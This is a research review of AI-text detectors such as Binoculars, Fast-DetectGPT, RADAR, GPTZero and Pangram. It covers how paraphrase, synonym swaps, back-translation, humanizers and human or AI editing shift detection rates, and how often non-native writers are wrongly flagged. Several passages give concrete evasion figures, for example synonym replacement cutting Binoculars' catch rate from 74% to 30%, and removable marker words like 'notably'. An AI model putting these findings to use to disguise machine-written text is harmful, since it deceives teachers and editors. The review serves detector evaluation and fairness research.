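### Repeated paraphrase, short texts and humanizers

*PADBen* (Zha, Min and Shanu, 2025) tested repeated paraphrase on single sentences and pairs of sentences. On pairs, Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.787 for unaltered model output to 0.606 after three rounds of paraphrase. RADAR's hardly changed, at 0.910 and 0.909, and Binoculars was near chance both times. Zha and colleagues describe catastrophic failure, which is too strong for RADAR's AUROC. But RADAR caught only about 14% of the AI sentences at a 1% FPR, with or without paraphrase. A single sentence holds too little evidence for a reliable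 accusation, whether or not it has been altered.

They also tested whether detectors could distinguish a model's paraphrase of a human-written sentence from its paraphrase of an AI-written one. RADAR scored 0.748, and the other zero-shot detectors scored close to chance. No detector could distinguish text paraphrased once from text paraphrased three times.

Shportko and Verbitsky put 201 AI texts through a commercial humanizer and compared three kinds of detector. Binoculars' F1 fell from 0.750 to 0.553. A RoBERTa classifier fell from 0.759 to 0.659, a real loss, although the paper describes it as almost none. Five simple measures of style, such as average word length and variation in sentence length, together fell from 0.721 to 0.668. A detector that combined all three lost more than the style measures did but still scored highest after rewriting, at 0.672. The scores before and after come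 from different sets of texts, and the second set had only 402, so differences of a few points mean little.

Rewriting optimised against detectors can be much more damaging. Shill and Nandi cite a 2026 paraphraser of this kind that reduced the average TPR to 0.1% at a 1% FPR.

### When paraphrase makes AI text easier to rank

Shill and Nandi's own experiment tests nine detectors on texts with ordinary alterations, including one pass of DIPPER. They took 720 AI texts and 1,440 human texts from RAID, and the same numbers from DetectRL. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of one half of the unaltered human texts. On the other half, the detectors flagged 1.1% of the RAID texts and 0.9% of the DetectRL texts, so any increase in false flags after an alteration must come from the alteration.

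On RAID, paraphrasing with DIPPER raised the AUROC of five detectors and lowered the TPR of all nine. The table gives the results for five of the nine, with every TPR measured at a 1% FPR.

| Detector | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, paraphrased | TPR, unaltered | TPR, paraphrased | TPR, synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.854 | 0.935 | 74% | 68% | 30% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.828 | 0.913 | 69% | 59% | 22% |
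| Average log-likelihood | 0.752 | 0.693 | 21% | 6% | 9% |
| RADAR | 0.874 | 0.857 | 24% | 21% | 16% |
| RoBERTa (ChatGPT answers) | 0.724 | 0.814 | 23% | 19% | 17% |

Binoculars ranked texts better after paraphrase but caught fewer of them because paraphrase made the AI scores more alike. Before paraphrase, 74% of AI texts lay above the threshold. To give an AUROC of 0.854, the rest must have outranked only about 44% of human texts on average. After paraphrase, 32% of AI texts lay below the threshold, but these outranked about 80% of human texts. The lowest-scoring AI texts had moved up a long way, which raised the AUROC. Some of the highest-scoring had fallen below the threshold, which lowered the TPR because it counts only texts above the threshold. This also fits the RAID result at a 5% FPR, where Binoculars neither gained nor lost much.

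Shill and Nandi conclude that the paraphraser leaves its own signature on the text. DIPPER is a language model that chooses probable words. Its effect on the TPR is less consistent than the RAID results suggest. On the DetectRL texts, the same paraphraser raised the TPR of five detectors, including Binoculars from 73% to 78%, and lowered it for three. One pass of an older paraphraser is now a weak way to hide AI text from a good zero-shot detector, though its effect depends on the texts.

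The choice of generator mattered more than any alteration for eight of the nine detectors. Binoculars had a perfect AUROC on ChatGPT text but 0.430 on text that MPT, an open model from 2023, produced by random sampling. That gap of 0.570 is about three times the largest loss from any alteration. MPT's basic version was not trained as an assistant, so it lacks much of the preference for probable words that these scores rely on. Both collections are in English and date from 2024, so figures for current models may differ.

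### Synonyms

Shill and Nandi's synonym test replaced about a fifth of the words in a typical document. It preserved meaning better than DIPPER, with an average similarity to the original of 0.92 against 0.87. Yet it cut Binoculars' TPR from 74% to 30%, while DIPPER's paraphrasing, which changed 96% of word positions, cut it to 68%. The number of changed words is a poor predictor of how much detection drops. DIPPER's replacements were probable under a language model, while the synonyms often were not.

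The measured shifts agree with the explanation from word probabilities. In units of the original gap between the average AI and human scores, the swaps moved AI text 0.74 towards the human side and human text 0.30 in the same direction. For the average log-likelihood, the shifts were 0.93 and 0.77, so the gap between AI and human text shrank much less.

RADAR's AUROC fell by only 0.008 under the same treatment, but its TPR at 1% FPR fell from 24% to 16%. Even after losing 44 points, Binoculars still caught almost twice as many AI texts as RADAR.

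### Altering the human text as well

Most experiments alter the AI texts and compare them with unaltered human texts, so the two groups differ in alteration as well as authorship. A detector that responded only to alteration would get a perfect AUROC of 1.0, even though it could not tell AI writing from human writing. If the experimenter altered both groups in the same way, its AUROC would drop to 0.5.

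One alteration inserts invisible characters, which change the tokens a program receives but not what a reader sees. When only the AI texts were altered, the AUROC of the average log-likelihood rose from 0.752 to 0.996. When both the human and AI texts were altered, it was 0.576, and the threshold that had flagged 1% of human texts flagged 98%. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 2% of the altered human texts with a small scoring model and 99.9% with a larger, better one. Stripping out the characters with a simple program restored every detector's original performance, but word changes can't be undone this way.

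Shill and Nandi tested 162 combinations of detector and alteration across both collections. Altering only the AI texts appeared to raise AUROC in 39 of them, and 31 of those gains were statistically significant. None of the gains remained significant when they altered the human texts too.

When human texts went through one pass of the paraphraser DIPPER, Binoculars flagged 14% of them as AI-written and Fast-DetectGPT flagged 20%. Suppose 100 of 1,000 essays are AI-written and all 100 have been paraphrased with DIPPER. If no honest student used it, Binoculars would catch 68 AI essays and wrongly flag 9 of the 900 human ones, so about 12% of its flags would be wrong. If 180 of the honest students had also used it on their own writing, Binoculars would wrongly flag about 25 of their essays and 7 of the other 720. Then 32 of its 100 flags would be wrong, although the same number of students had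 cheated.

Altering only the AI text can also overstate how much signal a detector loses. Synonyms lowered Binoculars' AUROC from 0.85 to 0.67 when only the AI texts contained them, but to 0.80 when both the human and AI texts did. Much of the loss came from a general shift in scores, and the difference between the groups remained largely in place. A low AUROC in a one-sided test is therefore weak evidence that the signal has gone. The shift is still a problem for a teacher who uses a fixed threshold and can't tell which essays contain swapped words.

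The best comparison depends on who alters text in practice. Altering only the AI text matches a setting where cheaters rewrite and honest writers don't, while altering the human text too matches one where everyone uses the same tools. Real classrooms lie somewhere between the two, so a useful experiment reports the true positive rate on altered AI text and the false positive rate on altered human text at the same threshold.

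Shill and Nandi found a similar problem with length. When they cut texts to 50 words, RADAR's TPR appeared to rise from 24% to 74%, but RADAR also flagged 61% of the human texts. Fast-DetectGPT's FPR stayed at about 1%, but its TPR fell from 72% to 32%.

They also tried paraphrasing as a defence, since it seemed to make AI text look more like AI text. They paraphrased each document five times and scored the results. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC on otherwise unaltered text fell from 0.95 to 0.81, because the paraphraser's style hid some of the difference between human and AI writing.

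### Back-translation

Shill and Nandi scored texts from DetectRL that had been back-translated with Google Translate, using the same threshold as before. Binoculars' TPR fell from 73% to 9%, Fast-DetectGPT's from 65% to 7% and the average log-likelihood's from 42% to 1%. These three flagged almost none of the back-translated human texts. RADAR's TPR rose from 41% to 43%, but it flagged 37% of those human texts.

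| Detector | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, only AI text back-translated | AUROC, both back-translated | Back-translated human texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.76 | under 1% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.76 | under 1% |
| Average log-likelihood | 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.85 | under 1% |
| RADAR | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 37% |

An AUROC of 0.25 means that a back-translated AI text ranked as more AI-like than an unaltered human text only a quarter of the time. The translation system had chosen words to which the scoring model gave low probability. This made both groups look so much more human that the AI texts scored as less AI-like than ordinary human writing. When both groups had been translated, the average log-likelihood still separated them well, with an AUROC of 0.85. RADAR shows the opposite pattern. The usual one-sided test, which translates only the AI texts,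 would show an improvement even though RADAR could barely distinguish AI from human writing.

Park and Kim (2026), in *Relational Over-Regularization*, got a different result with a newer model. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to back-translate both its own text and human text. The detector they trained, which measures how similar a document's sentences are to one another, missed 20.5% of unaltered Claude texts and wrongly flagged 0.7% of unaltered human texts. After back-translation, it missed only 4.8% of the Claude texts but flagged 49.8% of the human texts. When Claude paraphrased the human texts, the detector flagged 88.2% of them.

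The choice of translator probably explains much of the difference between the two experiments. Google Translate is a specialised system, and its wording received low probability scores. Claude writes like an assistant even when translating, so a human text it translates comes back in Claude's wording. Back-translation can therefore hide AI text or make human text look like AI, depending on the translator.

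Park and Kim use accuracy as their main measure and describe their test sets as balanced, but their published error rates fit a test set of about 51 human and 490 AI texts. A program that labeled every text in such a set as AI would be 90.6% accurate, and their detector was 90.59% accurate on paraphrased text.

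## Human editing and text written partly by AI

Most of the rewriting experiments started with text written entirely by a person or entirely by a model, then changed it. In much everyday writing, though, a person and a model both supply wording. To count a detector's mistakes on such text, researchers first have to decide what the correct label is.

### One letter with several histories

Suppose a local newspaper receives this letter from a resident:

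> The town closed its library on Mondays to save money. Visits fell by a third within a year. Most of the people who stopped coming were pensioners, who had used the reading room to keep warm in winter.

A resident may have written a clumsy draft of a letter about library cuts, containing all the facts, and asked a model to improve the prose, so that 24 of the 40 final words are the model's. Or a model may have written the draft and the resident replaced its invented details with real ones, leaving 16 of the model's words. The resident may also have written the whole letter without help.

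Given only the finished letter, a detector must assign it the same score in all three cases. If the correct answers differ, at least one of its results will be wrong. Distinguishing the cases requires a record of how the letter was written, such as an editing history.

Even with a complete record, somebody has to choose how much AI wording makes a text "AI-generated". Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, write this choice down as a number. They count the tokens that came from the model and call the text AI-generated if

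$$\frac{\text{tokens from the model}}{\text{all tokens}} \ge \tau.$$

Applied to the letter, with words in place of tokens, three plausible cut-offs give three different sets of labels:

| History | Words from the model | $\tau$ = 10% | $\tau$ = 50% | $\tau$ = 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human draft, polished by AI | 60% | AI | AI | human |
| AI draft, revised by a person | 40% | AI | human | human |
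| Person alone | 0% | human | human | human |

With a 50% cutoff, the resident who supplied every fact gets the label "AI" and the one who started from a machine's draft gets the label "human". Many editors would want the opposite. The result also depends on how the record counts corrections. Dycke and colleagues put human words that a model corrected in a separate category and don't count them towards the model's share. If all the polishing consisted of such corrections, the model's share in the top row would be zero.

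### What shared writing looks like

Dycke and colleagues had 99 people write short texts in an editor that logged every change. The writers could ask one of five models, including GPT-5.2, to continue the text or revise a passage, and could accept or reject what it offered. The researchers removed texts that contained a long passage pasted from elsewhere, which left 362 texts averaging 459 words. About a quarter of these were written by a person alone.

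Across the collection, the models supplied 51% of the tokens, and a text switched between human and AI wording 23 times on average, or about once every 20 words. Researchers usually build their test sets with a program, and the resulting texts can be quite different. One well-known set for finding the boundaries between human and AI passages has fewer than three switches per text. DetectRL labels all of its model-polished texts as AI, including some with no AI tokens when compared with the human original.

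The researchers then ran ten detectors on the logged texts with the cut-off $\tau$ at 50%. Seven of the eight open detectors flagged at least 95% of the texts below the cut-off. Badly placed thresholds explain much of this, since LogRank, one of the seven, still ranked the texts well, with an AUROC of 0.825. The two commercial detectors did much better, with an F1 of 0.91 for GPTZero and 0.93 for Pangram, compared with 0.74 for a program that always answers "AI". GPTZero flagged 11.5% of the texts below the cut-off and Pangram 15.5%, but some of those texts were up to half AI wording, so these rates don't show how often either detector flags text written without AI.

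Dycke and colleagues also tested a rule that a university might adopt, under which AI may polish a student's language but may not write sentences for other purposes. When every sentence with mostly AI wording counted as AI, GPTZero's F1 was 0.87 and Pangram's was 0.85. When polished sentences counted as acceptable, both scores fell to about 0.25. More than half of the acceptable sentences were counted as wrongly flagged, although for GPTZero this includes sentences on which it gave no verdict. The detectors recognized AI wording as well as before, but the rule depends on what the student asked the model to do, which can't be determined from the finished sentence.

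The choice of $\tau$ affects the score of even a single detector. When Dycke and colleagues varied $\tau$ between 10% and 50%, the F1 of a simple likelihood detector changed by 0.07 on their own texts and by 0.8 on a collection in which most texts contain little AI wording.

### AI drafts revised by people

In *Beemo*, Artemova, Lucas and colleagues (2024) had ten open models answer 2,187 prompts, such as requests for a summary or a story, and gave the answers to 25 experienced editors, all native English speakers. The editors checked facts and improved style, coherence and fluency, and their instructions did not mention evading detection. The guidelines recommended changing 20% to 40% of an answer, but the editors changed 70% on average, and some said that rewriting a section worked better than repairing it.

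For comparison, GPT-4o and a version of Llama 3.1 edited the same answers, following instructions that included making them sound more natural. The table gives four detectors' AUROC for separating each kind of text from human answers to the same prompts.

| Detector | AI text, unedited | Edited by experts | Edited by GPT-4o | Edited by Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
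| Average log-likelihood | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Entropy (reversed) | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| RoBERTa (GPT-2 output) | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Expert editing lowered Binoculars' performance by 0.23, while editing by a model lowered it by about 0.05. The amount of change doesn't explain the gap, because the experts changed 70% of each text, GPT-4o about 60% and Llama about 80%. A model that edits replaces probable words with other probable words. In a survey, the experts said that the answers were repetitive and over-explained and used complicated vocabulary, and that they had fixed those problems. Detectors probably rely on some of these habits, so editing that improved the answers also removed evidence that AI wrote them.

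The entropy detector averages how widely the scoring model's predictions spread at each position. Its AUROC was as low as 0.10, which means it nearly always ranked the two groups the wrong way round, so its score is useful when reversed. The reversed score, shown in the table, was the best of the 33 configurations that Artemova and colleagues tested, though they describe the detector as no better than guessing because of its low AUROC. Expert editing also reduced the reversed score's performance less than it reduced that of Binoculars.

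Beemo is a limited guide to current practice. It uses small and medium-sized open models from 2023 and 2024, and many of the answers are very short. The paper reports only AUROC, so it doesn't show how many edited answers a detector would catch at a strict threshold.

*Triospect* (Bao, Rong and colleagues, 2026) tested heavier editing, yet detection seems to have worsened less. Five annotators each revised 50 AI texts, 250 in all, from models that included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They swapped in synonyms, changed sentence syntax and reordered the argument within paragraphs, in equal proportion, until they had altered more than half of each text. Another annotator checked a tenth of the results for fluency and unchanged meaning.

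Bao, Rong and colleagues' main result is that Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.913 to 0.627 after rewriting, and its TPR at 1% FPR fell from 81% to 31%. Humans edited only 250 of the 4,000 rewritten texts, about 6%. The rest came from three commercial humanizers and from language models told to diversify a text or imitate a human sample. Bao and colleagues say that Fast-DetectGPT still identified the human-edited texts with high accuracy and that the commercial tools caused most of the drop.

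The two studies can be compared only loosely because they used different detectors, models and texts. The difference in the editors' tasks may matter most. Beemo's editors were native speakers trying to produce a good answer, whereas the Triospect annotators, all native speakers of Chinese, made prescribed substitutions and reorderings that could leave a model's phrasing and level of detail in place. If so, the share of words changed is a poor guide to how much human editing weakens detection.

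Triospect is designed to score what a text says separately from how it says it. A small language model simplifies the text, which removes much of the individual wording, and also produces a version that keeps the style but changes the subject. An existing detector scores the original and both versions, and a statistical model combines the three scores. With Fast-DetectGPT as the detector, this raised the AUROC on the rewritten texts from 0.627 to 0.850 and the TPR at 1% FPR from 31% to 44%. Nearly all of the gain came from the simplified version. The method takes about ten times as long to run.

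### Human drafts polished by AI

Saha and Feizi (2025), in *Almost AI, Almost Human*, started with 300 human texts in six kinds of writing, all from before language models came into wide use. Five models polished each text, either to a requested degree, from "extremely minor" to "major", or by changing a requested percentage of its words, from 1% to 75%. After dropping versions whose meaning had drifted, Saha and Feizi tested twelve detectors on the remaining set of about 14,700 texts. They set each detector's threshold to maximize accuracy on unedited human and AI texts, which gave most detectors a false positive rate between 1% and 8%.

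The older detector GLTR flagged 6.8% of the untouched human texts and 40.9% of those to which GPT-4o had made extremely minor changes. When models were asked to change only 1% of the words, GLTR still flagged 26.9%. Changing two words in a 200-word text is unlikely to raise the rate that much, so the models probably changed more than they were asked to. Beemo's model editors also exceeded their limit when told to change between 20% and 40%. In one of Saha and Feizi's examples, the polishing added missing commas, capital letters and italics for film titles. These changes make a casual diary entry look more like text that a language model would predict.

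The commercial detectors also flagged lightly polished texts. After extremely minor edits by Llama 2, the detector versions available in early 2025 flagged 32% of the texts (ZeroGPT), 43% (Pangram) and 65% (GPTZero). Detectors flagged texts polished by Llama 2 most often. On average, they flagged 46% of texts polished by its smallest version, compared with 23% for DeepSeek-V3. Two students who asked for the same help could therefore face different odds of being accused because they used different models.

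Most detectors also distinguished poorly between light and heavy AI polishing. One RoBERTa classifier flagged 48% of texts with minor polishing and 52% of those with major polishing. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 10.1% of texts when the AI was asked to polish 1% of the words and 9.6% when it was asked to polish 75%. Saha and Feizi call the flags on lightly polished texts false positives. A detector that flags essays with corrected commas and rewritten essays at similar rates would be of little use even to a teacher who forbids all AI help.

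Perrone and Romano studied the heavier end of the range, where a model rewrites a whole human text. Their matched design also includes the same model rewriting its own text. The table gives TPR at 1% FPR.

| Detector | AI text, unaltered | AI text, rewritten by the same model | Human text, rewritten by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 91.2% | 78.3% | 30.8% |
| Binoculars | 93.5% | 83.0% | 15.1% |
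| RADAR | 66.8% | 64.6% | 12.2% |

In both rewritten columns a model chose the final wording, yet detectors caught far more of the texts that began as AI writing. Perrone and Romano do not conclude that the origin of the ideas leaves a trace that survives rewriting, because the models also changed human texts more than their own. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different), the average change was 0.60 for human texts and 0.35 for AI texts. To separate the effect of origin from that of the amount of rewriting, they would need rewrites that change both kinds of text equally.

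Raidar, a detector from 2024, has a model rewrite a text and measures how much of it changes, on the principle that models alter AI text less than human text. In tests by Bao, Rong and colleagues, Raidar's AUROC fell only slightly after the texts had been humanized, from 0.929 to 0.911, but its TPR at 1% FPR fell from 77% to 41%.

Binoculars flags 15% of human-written text that a model has rewritten. A university that wants to catch such essays would therefore miss 85% of them, while one that allows the rewriting would have a false-positive rate on these essays fifteen times the 1% that the threshold was meant to guarantee. Shill and Nandi found a similar rate with a different paraphraser, with Binoculars flagging 14% of paraphrased human texts.

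### Estimating how much AI editing a text contains

A detector can estimate how heavily AI has edited a text instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. EditLens, by Thai, Emi and colleagues (2026), is the best-known example. Its training data include human-written texts and AI-edited versions of them. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship*, describe it as a regression model (one that predicts a number) that uses similarity between texts as a stand-in for AI involvement. Once trained, EditLens needs only the final text. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) treats scores below 0.16 as human, from 0.16 to 0.63 as edited, and above 0.63 as AI-generated.

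AI editing leaves some traces that a model can learn. The same paper reports that "notably" is 27 times as frequent in AI-edited text as in human text, "consequently" 21 times and "additionally" 6 times. EditLens takes the words as input, so it can use these traces, but the 14 measures of style in the paper's analysis don't capture them. A person who knows about these words can delete them.

EditLens performs better on some kinds of text than others. Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *MixDetect*, tested how well it sorts texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated, using cut-offs chosen on data from EditLens's own collection. Its average F1 over the three classes was 0.88 on that collection, 0.86 on text from a model family absent from its training data, and 0.67 on business emails. Binoculars, which was not built for three classes, scored 0.42 on the EditLens collection.

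The score has a more basic limit, because it measures distance from a human original. Heavy polishing would give the library letter a high score even though the resident supplied every fact. If the letter began as an AI draft, there is no human original to measure from. Zhao and colleagues make the related objection that the degree of AI involvement describes how someone wrote the text, which a detector's output doesn't directly show.

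### Finding the edited words

MixDetect, a system by Bao, Ren and colleagues, estimates AI editing word by word. For training, a program aligns each AI-edited text with its human original. Unchanged words score 0 and inserted words score 1. A substituted word scores between 0 and 1, with a higher score the more its meaning in context differs from that of the word it replaced. The model learns to predict, from the edited text alone, whether AI changed each word and by how much.

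The overall score is $S = QM$, where $Q$ is the share of words that AI changed and $M$ is the average size of those changes. If a model lightly alters 30 of the letter's 40 words, with an average change of 0.2, then $Q$ is 0.75 and $S$ is 0.15. If it instead inserts seven new words and leaves the original 40 alone, $Q$ is 7 out of 47, or about 0.15, $M$ is 1 and $S$ is again about 0.15. A general polish and an inserted claim can therefore get the same score, though an editor would probably care more about the claim. Deleted words get no score, because they leave nothing in the final text to mark.

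MixDetect is better at finding changed words than at judging the size of the change. It ranked a changed word above an unchanged one 88.5% of the time. For substituted words, the rank correlation between the predicted and measured size of the change was only 0.38, where 1 would mean the same order. When sorting texts into three classes, the version also trained on fully AI-generated text had an F1 of 0.92, and 0.87 on the business emails that gave EditLens trouble.

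Bao, Ren and colleagues also tested whether the score rises with any revision or only with AI editing. They used 86 essays, each with a first draft, the writer's own second draft and an AI-edited version. The average score was 0.011 for both human drafts and 0.594 for the AI-edited version, which scored highest of the three for every essay. This is good evidence that a writer's ordinary revisions don't raise the score.

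Results were weaker on AI text that people had edited, which the training data did not include. Beemo's expert edits changed 70% of the wording on average, but the version trained only on human and AI-edited text gave a lower score after editing in just 66.5% of cases. On a smaller collection that professional writers had edited, the score fell in 96.8% of cases. It fell about three times as much in passages the writers had marked as edited as in unchanged ones.

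Other detectors label whole sentences or look for the points where a text switches between human and AI writing. These work best when someone has pasted a few long passages into a document, where a watermark detector can also search for the stretch with the strongest signal. Dycke and colleagues show that they work poorly on text that people and AI wrote together. For their boundary test, they had to assume a fixed number of switches and chose five, but their texts averaged 23, so even a perfect detector would have missed most of the switches. The eight open detectors had a median F1 of 0.61. Seven of them flagged at least 93% of the human passages as AI, and the eighth flagged 43%.

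GPTZero wrongly flagged 18% of human sentences and Pangram 34%, again counting GPTZero's missing verdicts as errors. In a 20-sentence essay with ten human sentences, GPTZero would wrongly flag about two of them and Pangram about three. A page of highlighted sentences can therefore look more precise than it is, because some of the highlighted sentences may be ones the student wrote alone.

### What another paraphrase does to these estimates

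Zhao and colleagues replaced the continuous score with four classes: human, low AI, high AI and fully AI. "Low AI" means that a model edited the surface of a human text sentence by sentence, and "high AI" means that it was allowed to restructure sentences and reorganize the text while keeping the facts. The label comes from the instructions given to the model, so the researchers don't have to measure the text afterwards.

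The researchers built the classes from 600 BBC articles, 204 introductions to computer science papers and 599 very short stories, using GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and trained a separate classifier for each combination of text type and model. The classifier for news articles with GPT-4o as the editor put 98% of texts in the right class, compared with 73% for the academic introductions. The lower accuracy matters because many disputes over AI help arise in academic writing, though the smaller number of training texts may explain part of the drop.

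When Zhao and colleagues added versions that DIPPER had paraphrased once, accuracy on the news texts fell from 98% to 77%. The published percentages fit a test set of 359 unaltered and 270 paraphrased texts. If that was the test set, the classifier got only about 49% of the paraphrased texts right, and about 42% of those that DIPPER had paraphrased twice. When GPT-5.1 did the paraphrasing instead, accuracy was 62%, and 49% for a classifier trained on Claude's edits.

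Training on paraphrased examples restored most of the lost accuracy. Accuracy rose to 95% on the mixture with one round of DIPPER, and to 87% on text paraphrased by GPT-5.1, which the classifier had never seen. Adding examples with two rounds of paraphrase did not clearly improve accuracy further. As with other trained detectors, this training works best against rewriting that resembles the training data. The experiment did not include revision by people.

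Some of the errors also depend on how Zhao and colleagues define the right answer. They keep a text's original label after a paraphrase because they reason that rewording doesn't change how much AI contributed to the writing. But DIPPER is itself a language model. If it rewords a lightly polished human article from beginning to end, changing the article's label from "low AI" to "high AI" is arguably correct, yet the test counts it as a mistake. Changing the label to "human" can't be defended in this way, and Zhao and colleagues give an example of that error.

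Bao, Ren and colleagues assume the opposite, that a good score should rise whenever AI edits a text again. Their score rose on average for the Beemo answers, by 0.03 to 0.16 depending on the editing model, its instructions and the version of MixDetect. Those edits were meant to improve the answers, so the result doesn't show how the score would respond to a paraphraser built to escape detection, and Zhao and colleagues did not run EditLens on their paraphrased texts. If the resident's polished letter went through a paraphraser, the two groups would disagree about whether the correct estimate should stay the same or rise.

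## Human writers wrongly flagged, including non-native writers of English

Flagging a text that a person wrote alone is a false positive. A detector's false positive rate (FPR) is an average over many writers, so it can hide large differences between them. If a detector has an FPR of 5.5% for a tenth of a school's students and 0.5% for the rest, its FPR for the whole school is 1%. Most research on these differences asks whether detectors wrongly flag people who write in English as a second language more often than other writers.

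### The TOEFL experiment of 2023

The concern goes back to Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. From a Chinese educational forum, they collected 91 essays written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, all from 2020 or earlier, before ChatGPT existed. In March 2023 they ran these essays and 88 by American eighth-graders (aged about 13 or 14) through seven detectors publicly available online: Originality.AI, Quill.org, Sapling, Crossplag, GPTZero, ZeroGPT and one from OpenAI.

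On average, the detectors flagged 61.2% of the TOEFL essays and 5.2% of the American ones. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 18 were flagged by all seven detectors and only 2 by none.

Liang and colleagues blamed the false flags on predictable wording, which gives a text low perplexity. The 18 essays that every detector flagged had clearly lower perplexity than the rest. Earlier research on second-language writing had found a narrower vocabulary and simpler sentences, both of which would make the next word easier to guess.

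The researchers then used ChatGPT to change the essays' wording and ran the detectors again. Giving the TOEFL essays a richer vocabulary cut the average share flagged from 61.2% to 11.8%, and only one essay was still flagged by all seven detectors. Simplifying the vocabulary of the American essays raised the share flagged from 5.2% to 56.7%.

The first result is the stronger evidence. ChatGPT had rewritten part of each essay, so if the detectors had picked up its involvement, they should have flagged a larger share. The second result is harder to interpret because the simplified essays contained ChatGPT's wording, and the detectors may have reacted to that as well as to the plainer vocabulary.

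Liang and colleagues also checked whether experienced researchers write more predictably in a second language. They compared abstracts from 1,574 papers accepted at a large machine-learning conference with deadlines before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors based in countries where English is not the native language had lower perplexity, even among papers with similar review scores. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.03), but the study used country as a proxy for native language. Du and Koga (2025), in *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection*, object to a similar proxy in a study of journal letters, because many researchers at American institutions grew up speaking another language.

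### Why predictable writing looks machine-made

Smirnov (2026), in *Amplifying, Not Learning*, explains the error with a ratio. The best evidence about who wrote a text $x$ is

$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p(x \mid \text{AI})}{p(x \mid \text{human})},$$

which compares how likely an AI and a human are to produce it. A detector that scores plain predictability keeps a stand-in for the top of the fraction and drops the bottom.

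Suppose a model and a language learner answering an exam question would each write a certain sentence with a probability of one in a trillion. The sentence is then no evidence of which one wrote it. If a newspaper columnist would write it with a probability of only one in a thousand trillion, the same sentence is strong evidence that the model wrote it rather than the columnist. A detector that measures only how predictable the sentence is gives the learner and the columnist the same score. A detector can also estimate how likely a human would be to write the sentence, but the estimate depends on which humans are used for comparison, and it is usually unknown whether the writer is a learner or a columnist.

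### What the TOEFL experiment leaves open

Liang and colleagues describe their samples as relatively small. With 91 essays, chance could move a rate of 61% by about ten percentage points either way, far too little to explain a gap of 56 points. The larger worry is that the groups differed in much more than native language. One group wrote for a language test and the other for school assignments in another country, on different topics and probably at different ages.

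According to Turnitin, whose AI detector many universities use, all 91 TOEFL essays had fewer than 150 words. If the American essays were longer, length could also explain part of the gap.

The detectors were also early. Liang and colleagues note that most were built on GPT-2, a model from 2019, and that newer detectors might behave differently. Their result is good evidence that several widely available detectors wrongly flagged many of these test-takers in March 2023, but it doesn't establish the error rate of detectors in use today.

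### The reply from ETS

The most direct reply came from ETS, which runs the TOEFL and the GRE, an admission test for graduate schools. Yang Jiang and colleagues at ETS trained detectors on GRE essays and essays by ChatGPT, and compared the results for native and non-native writers. Jiang reports accuracy close to 100%. Hao (2026), also from ETS, summarises this work in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* as showing, on a large dataset, that carefully developed detectors need not be biased against non-native speakers.

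The two findings are compatible because a detector trained on many real essays by non-native candidates learns that simple, predictable English is often human. Hao points out that a standardised test makes this unusually easy. The questions are fixed, candidates write under supervision, and the testing company has a huge stock of genuine answers. A teacher who pastes a history essay into a public detector has none of these advantages.

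Keeping the advantage also requires retraining the detector as new models appear. Hao trained separate detectors on GRE-style essays from several OpenAI models. Those trained on GPT-4 and similar models did poorly on essays from o4-mini and GPT-5, while a detector trained on essays from all the models did well on each one. Retraining can change which human essays score high, so the testing company would also have to repeat the fairness check every time.

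Hao argues that the right response to biased detectors is safeguards and training, and that banning them would be an overreaction, like banning cars because of road accidents. He wants institutions to set common rules and to support any flag with other evidence, such as a log of the writer's keystrokes. ETS has an interest in the outcome because it needs a way to detect AI-written essays in its own tests.

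### Turnitin's test of its own detector

Turnitin tested its own detector on public collections of student writing by native and non-native speakers, using up to 2,000 texts per writer group at each length. For texts of at least 300 words, the difference in false positive rate between the groups was small and not statistically significant, and both rates were slightly above the company's 1% target. For texts of 150 to 300 words, the gap was larger and the rates were significantly above the target. Turnitin's product doesn't score texts under 300 words, so the company switched that limit off to test the shorter ones.

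Turnitin concludes that its detector is not biased between the two groups, which goes a little too far. At an FPR of 1%, a group of 2,000 texts produces only about 20 false flags. A real difference of half a percentage point could easily pass as chance, yet it would mean 50% more false accusations for one group. For longer texts of this kind, the test does rule out a gap anywhere near as large as the 2023 gap. Most of the non-native texts were short persuasive or informative pieces, because Turnitin found no comparable public collection of full-length university work.

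### Sixteen detectors on American school essays

Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, used far more data than Liang and colleagues and did not test a detector of their own. They combined three collections of persuasive essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 12, a total of 41,743 essays, of which English learners wrote 10,664. The learners and the other pupils were in the same school system and wrote the same type of essay, which removes much of the mismatch in the 2023 comparison.

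The study tested 16 open detectors, each set to the threshold where it misclassified human and AI texts at equal rates. That threshold is much looser than one a teacher should use. Twelve of the 16 rated learners' essays as more AI-like on average. The table shows nine detectors, and a positive number means learners did worse. The AUROC comes from a separate test on pupils' essays and AI essays written for the same kind of task.

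| Detector | AUROC | Learners' average result minus other pupils' |
|---|---|---|
| Desklib (trained) | 0.994 | +0.001 |
| Glimpse (zero-shot) | 0.948 | +0.047 |
| Binoculars (zero-shot) | 0.907 | +0.010 |
| Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-Neo (zero-shot) | 0.829 | +0.019 |
| BiScope, essay version (trained) | 0.805 | +0.016 |
| RADAR (trained) | 0.706 | −0.006 |
| Ghostbuster | 0.667 | +0.143 |
| DeTeCtive, MAGE version (trained) | 0.477 | +0.180 |
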